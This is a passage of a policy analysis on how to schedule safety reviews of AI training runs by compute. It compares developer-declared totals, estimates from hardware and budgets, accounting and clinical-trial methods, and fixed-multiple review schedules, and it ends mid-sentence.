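Even a finished project with complete records has no single compute total, because the figure depends on which work is counted. The best-documented case is Moshi, a speech model from the French laboratory Kyutai. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) uses Kyutai's logs of 3,534 training runs, along with its overall figures for the language model on which it built Moshi. The project used about 3 million GPU-hours. Training the final models took less than 4% of the compute. Architecture design and tuning took 71%, debugging and failed runs almost 14%, and safety analyses and ablations (experiments that remove one feature to see what it contributed) 11%.

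Assuming design and debugging came first and the ablations last, final training ran from about 85% to 89% of the project's compute. If all compute counts, a 25% mark falls during design work, before the model that reviewers want to see exists. The mark falls after about 1% of the project's compute has gone into final training if only the final models count.

Moshi is an extreme case, a new kind of model from a new laboratory, and López-Rauhut and colleagues warn against generalising directly from it. For the laboratory's more conventional language model, the final run took 15.5% of the compute. They compare this with 31% for BLOOM, an open language model, on a partial count, and about two-thirds for an earlier series of OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI.

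The institute's newer Olmo 3 family is closer to current practice, with reasoning models and several training stages. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, counted 8.34 million GPU-hours, of which development took 82.2%. They also cite an estimate, based on financial disclosures, that final runs account for 10 to 23% of spending on research compute at three major AI companies. Their breakdown makes it possible to move the boundary outwards and watch the quarter mark go with it:

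| What belongs to the run | Total, million GPU-hours | Quarter mark, million GPU-hours | Where the mark falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of the 32-billion-parameter model | 1.05 | 0.26 | 25% of the way through pretraining |
| All final stages of its reasoning version | 1.22 | 0.30 | 29% of the way through pretraining |
| Final runs of the whole family | 1.49 | 0.37 | depends on the order of the runs |
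| Final runs and development | 8.34 | 2.08 | during experiments, if these came first |
| The same, plus synthetic data | 13.2 | 3.3 | during experiments or data generation, if these came first |

GPU-hours only roughly track FLOP, especially in the last row, because the institute generated its synthetic data on a different type of chip. They are still close enough to show that adding the later stages of the same model moves the mark a little, and adding the experiments moves it out of the final run.

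A safety review is meant to examine a particular model, so a sensible compute total would count only the training that produced that model's weights. This would exclude failed runs and trial branches unless the developer continues from one of their checkpoints. For example, before changing its data, the LLM-jp team continued training from its 3.8-trillion-token checkpoint in eight different ways, for about 210 billion tokens each. Together these trials used 16% as many tokens as pretraining, but the final model's weights did not come from any of them.

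Following the weights also prevents a developer from leaving out the first month's compute by calling that month an experiment and starting the official run from its last checkpoint. Moshi's main model, for example, started from the weights of Kyutai's language model. Training that language model took 57% of all final compute, and the main model's own pretraining took 37%. A quarter of the way through that pretraining, the run was already about 70% complete, counting the inherited compute.

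It is hard to decide whether to count computations that shape a model without directly changing its weights. One example is generating task attempts, which it seems right to count because reinforcement learning cannot happen without them. In the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, generating attempts used 87% of the energy for training specific to the reasoning version. That training used only about 6% of the energy for the model's final stages, so the decision hardly moves the quarter mark for Olmo. It would matter for a developer that used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. If each took 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP and 40% of the reinforcement learning compute went to generating attempts, leaving the attempts out would move the mark from 4.8 × 10^25 to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

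Synthetic data is harder to account for. The European Commission generally counts the compute used to generate it, which makes sense for a threshold meant to add up everything that made the model capable. This is a problem for a progress fraction because the developer may generate most of the data before training begins. If generating data beforehand took 30% of the total compute, the run would pass its quarter mark before the first training step.

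The same problem is larger with a teacher model, a stronger model whose outputs a developer uses to train a weaker one. Suppose the teacher took 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train and the student takes 10^25. A quarter of the combined total is 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the student's whole run. It would be better to leave the teacher's training out of the fraction, even if a regulator wants to know about it for other purposes. The developer may not know the teacher's training compute if the model comes from another company. The LLM-jp team, for example, used models from Qwen and OpenAI to select and rewrite some of its text.

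### How much developers do plan

Large training runs are expensive, so developers budget for them in advance. They book clusters, assemble data to a target size, and use small experiments to choose how large a model to train and on how many tokens. The EU's AI Act also assumes that developers allocate compute before training starts.

The LLM-jp project supports this view to some extent. The team had a pretraining budget of about 10 trillion tokens and used 10.5 trillion, only 5% more. With mid-training included, the run was 17% over budget. A review at a quarter of the budget would have come after 2.5 trillion tokens, or 21% of the actual run, which most regulators could accept. However, Liu and colleagues give the budget in their account of the second phase, for which they ran trials from the 3.8-trillion-token checkpoint. That checkpoint came after the quarter mark, so the budget figure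 is weaker evidence of what the team knew at that point.

A booked cluster is also an imperfect guide, because developers use clusters for more than one run. Moshi's final training would have kept the 1,016 chips of its cluster busy for only about five days, in a project that lasted nine months. Kyutai also rented extra machines for three months. A frontier pretraining run is more likely to fill a cluster for months at a time, so the booking puts a practical limit on how far it can overrun. If the chips are free for another two weeks after a 100-day run, the developer can add 14% to the total, which moves the quarter mark from day 25 to about day 28. A margin in the rule can allow for uncertainty of that size, at least for pretraining. Reviewers would still be unable to tell from the booking whether later reinforcement learning on the same base model counts as part of the run.

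## Using the total that the developer declares

The simplest way to get a total for the model clause is to ask the developer for one. Before training starts, the developer declares a figure D, the compute it expects the run to use, and the review falls due at 25% of D. Nobody has to wait for the true total, T, and anyone who can see the compute count can tell when the moment has come. As a share of the actual run, the review takes place at

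f = 0.25 × D / T

so the rule works only as well as D predicts T.

### Declaring too much or too little

If a run uses T = 10^26 FLOP but the developer declared D = 4 × 10^26, the review falls due at 10^26 FLOP, just as training ends. If training stops a day earlier, no review falls due. Either way, the developer has obeyed the rule, but nobody has examined the model while training could still be stopped.

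If the developer declared D = 2.5 × 10^25, the review is due at 6.25 × 10^24 FLOP, or 6.25% of the way through the run. By then, the hypothetical 400-billion-parameter model would have been trained on about 2.6 trillion of its eventual 42 trillion tokens. The run would still be below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so the model would very probably pass. The developer could then continue to sixteen times as much compute without another review.

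A developer can honestly declare a total that is too high or too low. A cautious developer might declare the most its cluster could deliver to avoid having to ask again, while another might declare only what its board has approved so far. But the rule rewards exaggeration, since a high figure postpones the hold and takes no effort to declare. A low figure brings the hold forward but makes the review easier to pass.

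Heim and Koessler argue that developers can't easily get round a rule based on training compute, because using less compute generally produces a weaker model. This doesn't apply to declared compute, since a company can write 4 × 10^26 on a form instead of 10^26 and train exactly the same model. Heim and Koessler also argue that the expense of a large run gives companies a strong incentive to estimate its compute accurately, but that doesn't necessarily give them a reason to share the accurate figure with a regulator.

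### Forecasts that the law already requires

European law has relied on developers' forecasts since August 2025. *Article 52* of the AI Act, as it stood on 27 July 2026, requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities "or it becomes known that it will be met". *Recital 112*, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles, explains that training "takes considerable planning which includes the upfront allocation of compute resources", so developers can know before training ends whether a model will pass the threshold.

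The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe what this forecast, made before the large pretraining run, should include. The developer has to notify the Commission if it can reasonably foresee that the model is reasonably likely to meet the threshold. The notification gives the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and describes the method. The developer should also document its assumptions and the uncertainties. If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer should keep monitoring its actual and expected compute, during training and afterwards, in case the model turns out to meet the threshold. When these duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, the Commission expected notifications within two weeks, even for models that developers were still planning to train.

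The European Commission already receives something close to a declared total, at least for large models headed for the European market. Confidentiality need not be an obstacle to declaring one. According to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, developers submit notifications through EU SEND, a platform that protects the confidentiality of submissions.

Article 52 does not require a developer to correct its estimate, even if it notifies the Commission of a model at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and then trains it to 10^26. The larger total would not affect a threshold that the model has already passed, but it would move the quarter mark of the run from 3.75 × 10^24 to 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes a separate duty to keep technical documentation up to date, including information on computational resources. The AI Office, the part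 of the Commission that supervises these models, can see this documentation on request, so an official who asked would find out about the larger run.

The guidelines allow a 30% error margin only because compute is difficult to estimate. They do not require the developer to keep to its plan, so a developer that doubles the length of pretraining has not breached the margin. The guidelines are also not legally binding, though the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

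This summer's amendment to the AI Act, Regulation 2026/1744, seems not to have changed the notification duty. The Commission's consolidated text marks amended passages, and none are marked in Article 52. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* also reports that the provisions on general-purpose models continue as planned. The Commission did gain the power this summer to fine the developers of these models, which Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) dates to 2 August 2026.

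The United States briefly had a comparable duty. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report current and planned training runs above 10^26 operations, and in September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports that would also cover runs planned for the next six months. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department adopted the rule, so there is no public series of forecasts to compare with finished runs.

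### The declared total as a ceiling

A stricter rule would treat D as a ceiling. The developer could not train past it without declaring a new total and passing another review. This would remove most of the benefit of understating the total. The developer that declared 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP would easily pass its review at 6.25 × 10^24, but would have to stop again at 2.5 × 10^25, which in this example is a quarter of the true total. It would then declare 10^26 and could continue only if the model passed a review at that point, so understating the total would gain it nothing but an extra review.

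A ceiling should allow for small overruns. The LLM-jp team exceeded its pretraining budget by 5%, and repeating steps after crashes can add about as much, so a strict ceiling would halt some runs for trivial reasons. An allowance of 10% above D would cover most of these overruns, but it should apply only once per run, because eight successive increases of 10% would more than double the total.

Overstatement is harder to deal with, because a developer that declares 4 × 10^26 FLOP and uses 10^26 never reaches its ceiling. A developer can also overstate its total at each renewal. At 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the developer in the example could declare 10^27 instead of 10^26, and the next review would not be due until 2.5 × 10^26, which is more compute than the run would use.

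The rule therefore has to limit how far each declaration can raise the ceiling. If a new total can be at most four times the old one, a run with a first ceiling of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP can have later ceilings of 10^26, 4 × 10^26 and so on. A quarter of each new total is simply the old ceiling, so the quarter-mark review and the ceiling review fall at the same moment. The reviews then take place at:

| Review | Compute used | Declared total in force before the review |
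|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.25 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 3 | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| 4 | 4 × 10^26 FLOP | 4 × 10^26 FLOP |

Each amount is four times the one before, so this is a fixed-multiple schedule, although the developer still fills in a form at every step. With a maximum factor of two, the ceilings would be 2.5 × 10^25, 5 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. A developer can raise its ceiling by less than the maximum factor and have more frequent reviews, but it cannot raise it by more.

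The only real choice left to the developer is the first total. A regulator could remove that choice too, for example by setting the first ceiling at twice the compute of the last model the developer put through a review. The declaration would then help reviewers plan their work, but it would no longer determine how late a review could fall due.

### Making a high figure expensive

If developers keep control of the first figure, the regulator can discourage a high one, most simply by charging a fee on declared compute. Heim and Koessler put the cost of the chips for 10^26 FLOP at about $70 million, using a rental price that they call rather optimistic. At that price, leaving the chips idle for 14 days of a 100-day run costs about $10 million. A developer that declares 4 × 10^26 FLOP instead of 10^26 to escape the hold adds 3 × 10^26 to its declaration, so a fee of about $3.3 million per 10^26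 FLOP, less than 5% of the cost of the compute itself, would cancel the saving.

However, the calculation leaves out the cost of delaying the model's release, which for a leading developer may well exceed the cost of the idle chips. A regulator cannot easily find out how much a two-week delay would cost a company, and a fee high enough to deter exaggeration would also fall on honest developers of very large models. A deposit would be better targeted. The developer would pay it on the whole of D and get it back in proportion to the compute it used, losing only the share for unused compute.

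A deposit penalises stopping early. A developer that found something alarming in its model at 60% of D would lose money by abandoning the run, which is perverse for a safety rule. The regulator could return the deposit to developers that stop for safety reasons, but it would have to judge whether those reasons were genuine.

It may be better to discourage inflated declarations with requirements that are useful in themselves. Heim and Koessler suggest that an estimate made before training can determine the precautions taken during it, such as strong cybersecurity for runs that use a lot of compute. A developer that declared 4 × 10^26 FLOP would then have to protect the weights from the first day as securely as a run of that size requires. By contrast, Kodama and Chen report that under the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, security measures may be stricter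 for models further along in development. That makes sense for protecting weights, but security that starts low and rises with progress would do little to discourage an inflated declaration.

Reviewers' compute could work in the same way. If the developer must give them 1% of D, declaring 4 × 10^26 FLOP means giving them 4 × 10^24 FLOP, worth about $2.8 million at Heim and Koessler's price. An honest declaration of 10^26 FLOP would cost it $0.7 million. The difference would at least pay for more tests, though it is much less than the cost of a two-week hold. Stricter security would not do much to deter an inflated declaration either if the developer already keeps all its large models in the same well-protected data centre.

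### Revisions during the run and a comparison afterwards

Even an honest forecast goes out of date. A rule could require the developer to confirm or revise D every month, and immediately if its expectation changes by more than 10%, with a date and a reason each time. The European Commission has a similar but narrower requirement. A developer that persuades the Commission that a model above the threshold does not have high-impact capabilities or present systemic risk must notify it again if the facts behind that decision change substantially, or if the developer's information turns out to be substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading.

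Revisions create another loophole if the review moves with the latest declared total. A developer that declared 10^26 FLOP could double D at 2.4 × 10^25, the day before the review in a 100-day run, and move the review from 2.5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25. Doubling D again shortly before that point would move the review to 10^26. An increase in D should therefore leave the existing review in place and add a later one.

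A decrease in the declared total causes the opposite difficulty. Suppose that a developer declared 4 × 10^26 FLOP, has used 5 × 10^25, and now expects to finish at 10^26. The new quarter mark is 2.5 × 10^25, which the run has already passed. At best, the rule can require an immediate hold, with half the run complete. This gives the developer a reason to delay reporting the decrease. The date and reason given for a change help because officials can later compare them with internal budgets and messages to see what the developer's staff knew at the time.

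The regulator can also compare D with T after the run. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists the possibility of verification after training among the advantages of compute for regulators, but part of the Joint Research Centre's study discusses the challenges of verifying declared runs.

A single run that stops short of its declared total would prove little, since a developer can have good reasons to stop early. Repeated shortfalls would be stronger evidence. If honest errors were equally likely in either direction, the chance that five runs in a row would all finish below their declared totals would be 1 in 32. But an honest developer might also declare a high figure to be safe, and completing five runs of this size could take years. The comparison between declared and actual compute also needs a fixed date, because training can resume on a model that seemed finished. That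 date could be the model's release, or the point when six months have passed without further training.

By then it is too late to correct the timing of that run's reviews. A late notification does not postpone a developer's other duties under European law, which the European Commission says apply from the moment the model met the condition, even if the developer failed to notify. The developer can still supply missing documents and, if it kept a checkpoint from the true quarter mark, give that to reviewers, but their findings can no longer stop the training that followed. The comparison is therefore mainly useful for the next run, when the regulator can trust the developer's figure less, or impose a penalty that makes the developer declare its total more carefully.

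### How accountants measure unfinished work

Accountants have long had to measure progress as a fraction of an uncertain total. A builder with a three-year contract reports part of the price as revenue each year, before anyone knows what the job will cost. IFRS 15, the international accounting standard for revenue that took effect in 2018, requires companies to measure their progress on such contracts and report revenue accordingly. Many accountants still call this the percentage-of-completion method.

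Under IFRS 15, a company can measure progress by inputs or by outputs. An input method compares what the company has put in so far, such as costs, labour hours or machine hours, with the total it expects to need. An output method measures what the customer has received, for example through surveys of the finished work, milestones or units delivered. The progress fraction of a training run is an input measure that counts operations instead of machine hours. An output measure would assess what the model can do.

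The company has to measure progress again at the end of every reporting period, using its current estimate of the total. Suppose a builder has a contract priced at $120 million and expects costs of $80 million. When it has spent $20 million, the job is 25% complete by cost, and revenue to date is $30 million. By the next reporting date the builder has spent $22 million in total, but it has found bad ground under the site and now expects costs of $110 million. The job is now only 20% complete and revenue to date falls to $24 million, so the builder removes $6 million of the revenue it had already recorded.

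Much of this would suit a training rule. Fixed dates for new estimates are better than revisions made only when the developer thinks they are necessary, because a developer that says nothing on a fixed date can be taken to stand by its last estimate. IFRS 15 requires a company to use one method consistently for each obligation and for similar ones. Under the same requirement, a developer could not count tokens in one run and chip-hours in the next, depending on which put the review later. The standard also excludes from the measure of progress the cost of significant waste that the price did not allow for, such as spoiled materials. By analogy, steps repeated after a crash would not count as progress, so the progress fraction would not jump each time the hardware failed.

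The end point carries over least well. A building contract describes what the builder has to deliver, and the customer can refuse to pay for an unfinished bridge. The estimate of total cost may be wrong, but both sides have agreed on what is being built. A developer training a model for its own use decides when the model is finished, and can change its mind without asking anyone. Accounts are also easier to correct than the timing of a review. The builder can reverse $6 million of revenue with one entry, but a regulator that discovers at 80% of a run that the review should have taken place at 25% can't undo the training in between.

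Errors also have different effects in accounting and in safety reviews. A builder that overestimates its progress by 5 percentage points overstates its revenue to date by 5% of the contract price. A late safety review may make no difference, or reviewers may first see a dangerous ability weeks after the model gained it. An investor might average the errors over a company's many contracts, but averaging them over many training runs would not make up for the one late review that mattered.

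Under IFRS 15, a company that lacks the reliable information needed to measure its progress cannot report revenue based on a guessed percentage. Early in a contract, it may be unable to judge the outcome but still expect to recover its costs. It then reports revenue equal to its costs so far, and no profit, until it can make a reasonable estimate. This fallback uses only the amount already spent. The equivalent for a training run is to set reviews at fixed amounts of compute, which officials can count without knowing how much is still to come.

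The European Commission's guidelines use a similar fallback for companies that modify another developer's model. Under these guidelines, such a company takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute. A fraction works reasonably well here because the original model's training run has usually finished, so its total compute is fixed. If the company cannot find out or estimate that total and the original model has systemic risk, the guidelines substitute one-third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

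## Estimating the total from hardware, budgets and earlier runs

A regulator can get an estimate of a training run's total compute from evidence other than the developer's statement. A large run leaves evidence in chip rentals, stored text, invoices and electricity contracts, and the developer's earlier models give some idea of its size. An auditor can use any of these to work out a reference total, R, and the review then falls due when the run's compute reaches 0.25 × R.

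### Chips and booked time

Suppose a developer books 100,000 chips for 90 days. Each has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly that of an Nvidia H100, and the run achieves 40% of it. Ninety days is about 7.8 × 10^6 seconds, so

R = 10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

A quarter of that is 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which the cluster reaches after 22.5 days. If the developer then extends the booking and trains for 180 days, total compute doubles and the review will have taken place only 12.5% of the way through the run.

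The cloud provider knows how many chips it has rented out and for how long. Heim and Koessler note that providers could verify a customer's use of compute without disclosing proprietary details. Utilisation is harder to find out. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI models, gives 30 to 50% as typical for large runs in *Estimation*, its methods documentation. Its separate analysis of what drives growth in training compute had utilisation estimates for only 22 models.

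If the auditor assumes 40% and sets the review at 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP, a different utilisation has this effect:

| Actual utilisation | Total over 90 days | Day of the review | Share of the run complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP | 30 | 33% |
| 40% | 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP | 22.5 | 25% |
| 50% | 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP | 18 | 20% |

Setting the review by date removes this error, because a 90-day run at any steady utilisation has used a quarter of its compute by day 22.5. But utilisation can fall sharply when reinforcement learning begins, because chips reach a smaller share of their peak speed while generating attempts. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes utilisation of 15 to 35% for pretraining and 5 to 20% for reinforcement learning, though its appendix gives 1 to 10% for the latter. If the developer pretrains for 60 days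 at 40% and spends the other 30 days on reinforcement learning at 10%, the run has already used a third of its total compute by day 22.5.

The length of the run is a larger source of error. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, training runs have been getting longer by a factor of about 1.4 each year. If last year's run took 90 days, this year's would take 126 on that trend. An auditor who assumed 90 days again and scheduled a review for day 22.5, a quarter of the way through, would actually hold it 18% of the way through.

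A run can also need more than one cluster. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect as saying that the compute for that model "was not available as part of one cluster". If a second cluster of the same size joins the example run on day 45, the total compute rises by half, and the review on day 22.5 will have taken place at 17% of the total instead of 25%.

An auditor could avoid missing a cluster by counting all the developer's chips, but this gives an upper limit on the run's compute that is much too high for timing a review. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s in December 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. At 40% utilisation, that many chips would perform about 5.4 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, 17 times the total in the example. A training run would get only part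 of this compute, because OpenAI used roughly half of its compute that year to serve customers and also needed some for experiments.

### Model size and data

An auditor with access to the developer's systems can use the formula 6 × P × D instead. The auditor can get the number of parameters, P, from a saved checkpoint, and can check the model's settings for how many of them it uses for each token. The auditor can also measure the developer's text collection to get a first estimate of the number of training tokens, D.

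*Measuring Training Compute*, guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes this kind of calculation as more precise than one based on chips, and often preferable. It accepts simplifications that together change the total by less than 5%, so the error on a finished run can be very small.

During a run, however, the developer may not have decided on D, and a second pass through the same text doubles it. The supply of text also does little to limit D. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) cites an estimate of around 300 trillion tokens in the world. Training the hypothetical 400-billion-parameter model on all of them once would take 7.2 × 10^26 FLOP, 7.5 times as much as training it on the planned 40 trillion tokens.

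Epoch AI calculated a training total of 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP for Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth from the model's parameter count and dataset size. It marked the figure as preliminary because Meta was still training the model, but classed it as "high-precision". That label is reasonable for the multiplication, but it does not account for the possibility that Meta would change the amount of training.

The auditor also has to measure R and the compute used so far in the same way. Developers often discard intermediate results to save memory and compute them again when needed. The Frontier Model Forum recommends leaving these repeated operations out of the count because they do not make the model more capable. If the training program repeats the whole prediction step, the chips perform 8 operations per parameter for each token instead of 6. An auditor who took R from the formula but counted every operation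 on the chips would then call the review too early, at about 19% of the run.

### Budgets and power contracts

Money gives a much rougher estimate. Denain and Wu convert compute into cost, and their formula works equally well in the other direction:

compute = spending × (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) / price per chip-hour

They assume a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second for most models, a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, and the pretraining utilisation of 15 to 35% given above. Across these ranges, $100 million buys between 1.8 × 10^25 and 8.3 × 10^25 FLOP, a more than fourfold spread.

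The estimate is more uncertain if the auditor knows only the company's overall research budget, not the budget for the run itself, because the auditor must also guess what share went to the run. Denain and Wu estimated how much of three developers' spending on research and development compute went to the final training of released models. Their estimates were 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024 and, over slightly different periods, 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two Chinese developers that had disclosed their accounts before listing on the stock exchange.

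For Anthropic, Epoch AI takes a press report of $4.1 billion spent on training models in 2025 as the company's research compute. If between 9.6% and 22.6% of that went to final runs, and Anthropic's chips cost and performed like those in Denain and Wu's calculation, those runs used between 7 × 10^25 and 7.7 × 10^26 FLOP. The upper figure is eleven times the lower one, and both are totals for all the models that Anthropic trained with the money, not just one. Budgets also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *Publications* page puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, growing fourfold a year.

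A power contract limits the number of chips a site can run. To estimate a cluster's power demand, Epoch multiplies the rated power of a chip by the number of chips, then by 1.82 for the rest of the server equipment and by 1.08 for cooling and other losses in the building. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need about 138 megawatts. An auditor can work backwards from a 138-megawatt contract to about 100,000 chips, if they are H100s.

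Newer chips do more computation per watt. OpenAI's power capacity grew about 9.5-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, from about 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts, while Epoch AI estimates that its computing power grew about 17-fold. An auditor who applied the 2023 ratio of computing power to electrical power to the 2025 gigawatt figure would have estimated little more than half of the chips' real computing power. Epoch AI could not find a rated power for some chips, including Google's TPU v5p.

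Caputo says regulators can use compute and energy to track which companies are scaling up pretraining, though he expects rules built on pretraining to work less well as developers turn to reasoning methods. Regulators could more realistically use a power contract to find out who is training a large model than to time a review, because the contract gives no end date for any particular run.

### The previous run and a growth factor

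An auditor can establish from the logs how much compute the developer's last completed run used. Multiplying that figure by an expected growth factor gives a reference total for the next run before it starts. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. If a developer's last run used 6 × 10^25 FLOP a year ago, the new run should use about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, or between 2.4 × 10^26 and 3.6 × 10^26 across that interval.

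This interval describes the average growth of the largest models, and a single company's next run can fall far outside it. Fivefold annual growth would have multiplied compute by about 56 in the two and a half years after GPT-4. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) notes that most state-of-the-art models of that period used less than three times as much compute as GPT-4.

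GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on the later stages of training a smaller model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP for pretraining if it had followed the pattern of earlier GPT models, each roughly a hundred times larger than the one before. Epoch's rough estimate for GPT-4.5 is 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If GPT-5 used no more than that, a regulator following the old pattern would have set the review at 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, a quarter of the predicted total but at least about four times the whole run's compute.

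The annual growth rate would have given a better estimate. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August, and fivefold growth a year is a factor of about 2.2 over six months. The reference total would have been 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, and the review would have come at 56% of the run or later. A regulator that lowered its growth factor after GPT-5 could then underestimate the total for GPT-6, which Epoch expects to use more compute than GPT-4.5.

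### How accurate outside estimates have been

Epoch AI grades the estimates in its database and gives a 90% interval for each grade. "Confident" estimates should be within a factor of 3 of the true value, "likely" ones within 10, and "speculative" ones within 31. The table shows where a review at a quarter of the reference total could fall if the error reached these limits, along with the Frontier Model Forum's 5% tolerance:

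| Error in the reference total | If it is too low | If it is too high |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24% of the run | 26% of the run |
| Factor of 3 | 8% | 75% |
| Factor of 10 | 2.5% | the run ends first |
| Factor of 31 | 0.8% | the run ends first |

Heim and Koessler consider the exact details of measurement not critical for compute thresholds, because the compute used for large runs increases about fourfold each year. But when a review is scheduled at a fraction of a run's total compute, even an error well under fourfold in estimating that total can put the review in the wrong half of the run.

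When a developer publishes too little for a direct calculation, Epoch sometimes estimates a model's compute from its scores on standard tests, using curves fitted to models with known compute. Epoch checked the method by leaving out models with known compute and estimating their compute from the others. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5. For example, DeepSeek-V2 used 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method gave 4.6 × 10^24. An average error would put the review between 11 and 55% of the run. Epoch does not apply the method to reasoning models, and an auditor could not use it during training because it requires the finished model's scores.

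Neither Epoch nor the developers appear to have published a training compute figure for any closed frontier model released in 2026. Epoch's list of models above 10^25 FLOP contains 33 entries and stops in mid-2025. In September 2026, Epoch's summary still listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch's publications from 30 October to 18 November cover chips, spending and the performance of the latest models, but include no new estimate of training compute. A regulator that wanted a reference total for one of these 2026 models would therefore need a legal right to see contracts and logs.

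### Updating the estimate, as clinical trials do

Even with that access, an estimate made at the start will often need correcting. Medical researchers have a method for a similar problem. In a trial comparing a new drug with a placebo, a committee examines the results several times before the end, in case the drug is clearly working or doing harm. Each of these interim analyses adds a chance of mistaking a useless drug for an effective one. If researchers accept a 5% risk of that mistake at each of five evenly spaced analyses, the risk over the whole trial is about 14%. They therefore limit the total risk, often to 5%, and divide it among the analyses.

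The division depends on how much of the trial's information has arrived. In a survival trial, the information comes mostly from deaths, so the information fraction is the number of deaths so far divided by the number at the end. Researchers may not know that final number in advance, for instance when the trial closes on a fixed date regardless of how many deaths have occurred.

Earlier methods fixed the number and spacing of the analyses in advance. Lan and DeMets (1983), in *Discrete Sequential Boundaries for Clinical Trials*, showed that researchers need to fix only a curve, the spending function, which sets how much of the allowance they may have used by each information fraction. The simplest curve is a straight line:

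allowance used so far = 0.05 × information fraction

At each analysis, the researchers may use whatever the line permits at that point, minus what they have already used. In this invented trial, they first expect 400 deaths, then 500, and finally record 480:

| Analysis | Deaths so far | Expected total | Estimated fraction | Allowance for this analysis | Allowance used in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
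| First | 100 | 400 | 25% | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| Second | 250 | 500 | 50% | 0.0125 | 0.025 |
| Final | 480 | 480 | 100% | 0.025 | 0.05 |

The first analysis actually took place at 21% of the information, so it used slightly more than its share. The limit still holds because the final analysis gets only what is left. If the expected total had jumped to 1,000 deaths after the first analysis, a second analysis at 200 deaths would have been at 20% of the information. The line permits a total of 0.01 by that point, which is less than the researchers had already used, so they would have had no allowance for declaring the drug effective until after the 250th death.

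A regulator could re-estimate R during a training run in much the same way. Suppose that on day 60 the developer in the cluster example extends its booking from 90 to 180 days. The quarter mark moves from day 22.5 to day 45. Day 45 has already passed, so the regulator calls a second review immediately, a third of the way through the longer run.

The spending function itself would work well for allocating the compute that reviewers use for tests. Suppose the regulator fixes the reviewers' compute allowance at 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 1% of the first reference total, and releases it in proportion to estimated progress. Reviewers can use a quarter of it by day 22.5. After the extension, day 90 is the halfway point, so they can use another quarter by then, which leaves half for the rest of the run. They never exceed the fixed amount, no matter how often the estimate changes.

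Controlling the risk of a wrong decision is much harder. Reviewers have no agreed limit on the chance of passing a dangerous model during a run, and they cannot calculate how much of such a limit each review would use. Statisticians can make this calculation for a drug trial because they know how much the results would vary by chance if the drug had no effect, and how much data successive analyses share. Nobody can calculate in a similar way how often a dangerous model would pass a set of safety tests. Two reviews might also miss the same flaw, for example because neither tested for it.

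The amount of compute used is also a poor measure of how much reviewers know about a model's safety. Each death in a drug trial adds to what researchers know about the drug, but reviewers learn nothing about a model's safety from another day of training unless they test how the model has changed.

The guarantee also assumes that researchers do not time their analyses based on how well the drug seems to be working, whereas an AI developer may extend a run because the model is improving quickly. Researchers can correct for a misjudged fraction at the last analysis, when they know the total, but a mid-run review has to decide whether training may continue before anyone knows it.

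## Reviews at fixed amounts of compute

A regulator can leave the total out of the rule altogether. The first review falls due at some amount of compute, c, and each later one at the same multiple, r, of the one before:

c, r × c, r² × c, r³ × c, …

The developer must keep passing reviews for as long as it trains. The schedule is the same fixed-multiple one that results from limiting how fast a declared total may rise, but here the developer declares no total. With c = 10^25 FLOP and r = 4, the first four reviews come at 10^25, 4 × 10^25, 1.6 × 10^26 and 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP, and anyone who can read the compute count knows when the next one is due.

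The schedule still needs a rule for where a run starts, though not for where it ends. Otherwise, a developer that builds on existing weights could restart the compute count at zero.

### What the schedule guarantees

Suppose a run ends at a total of T, which is at least c, and its last review was at r^k × c. The run stopped before the next review, so

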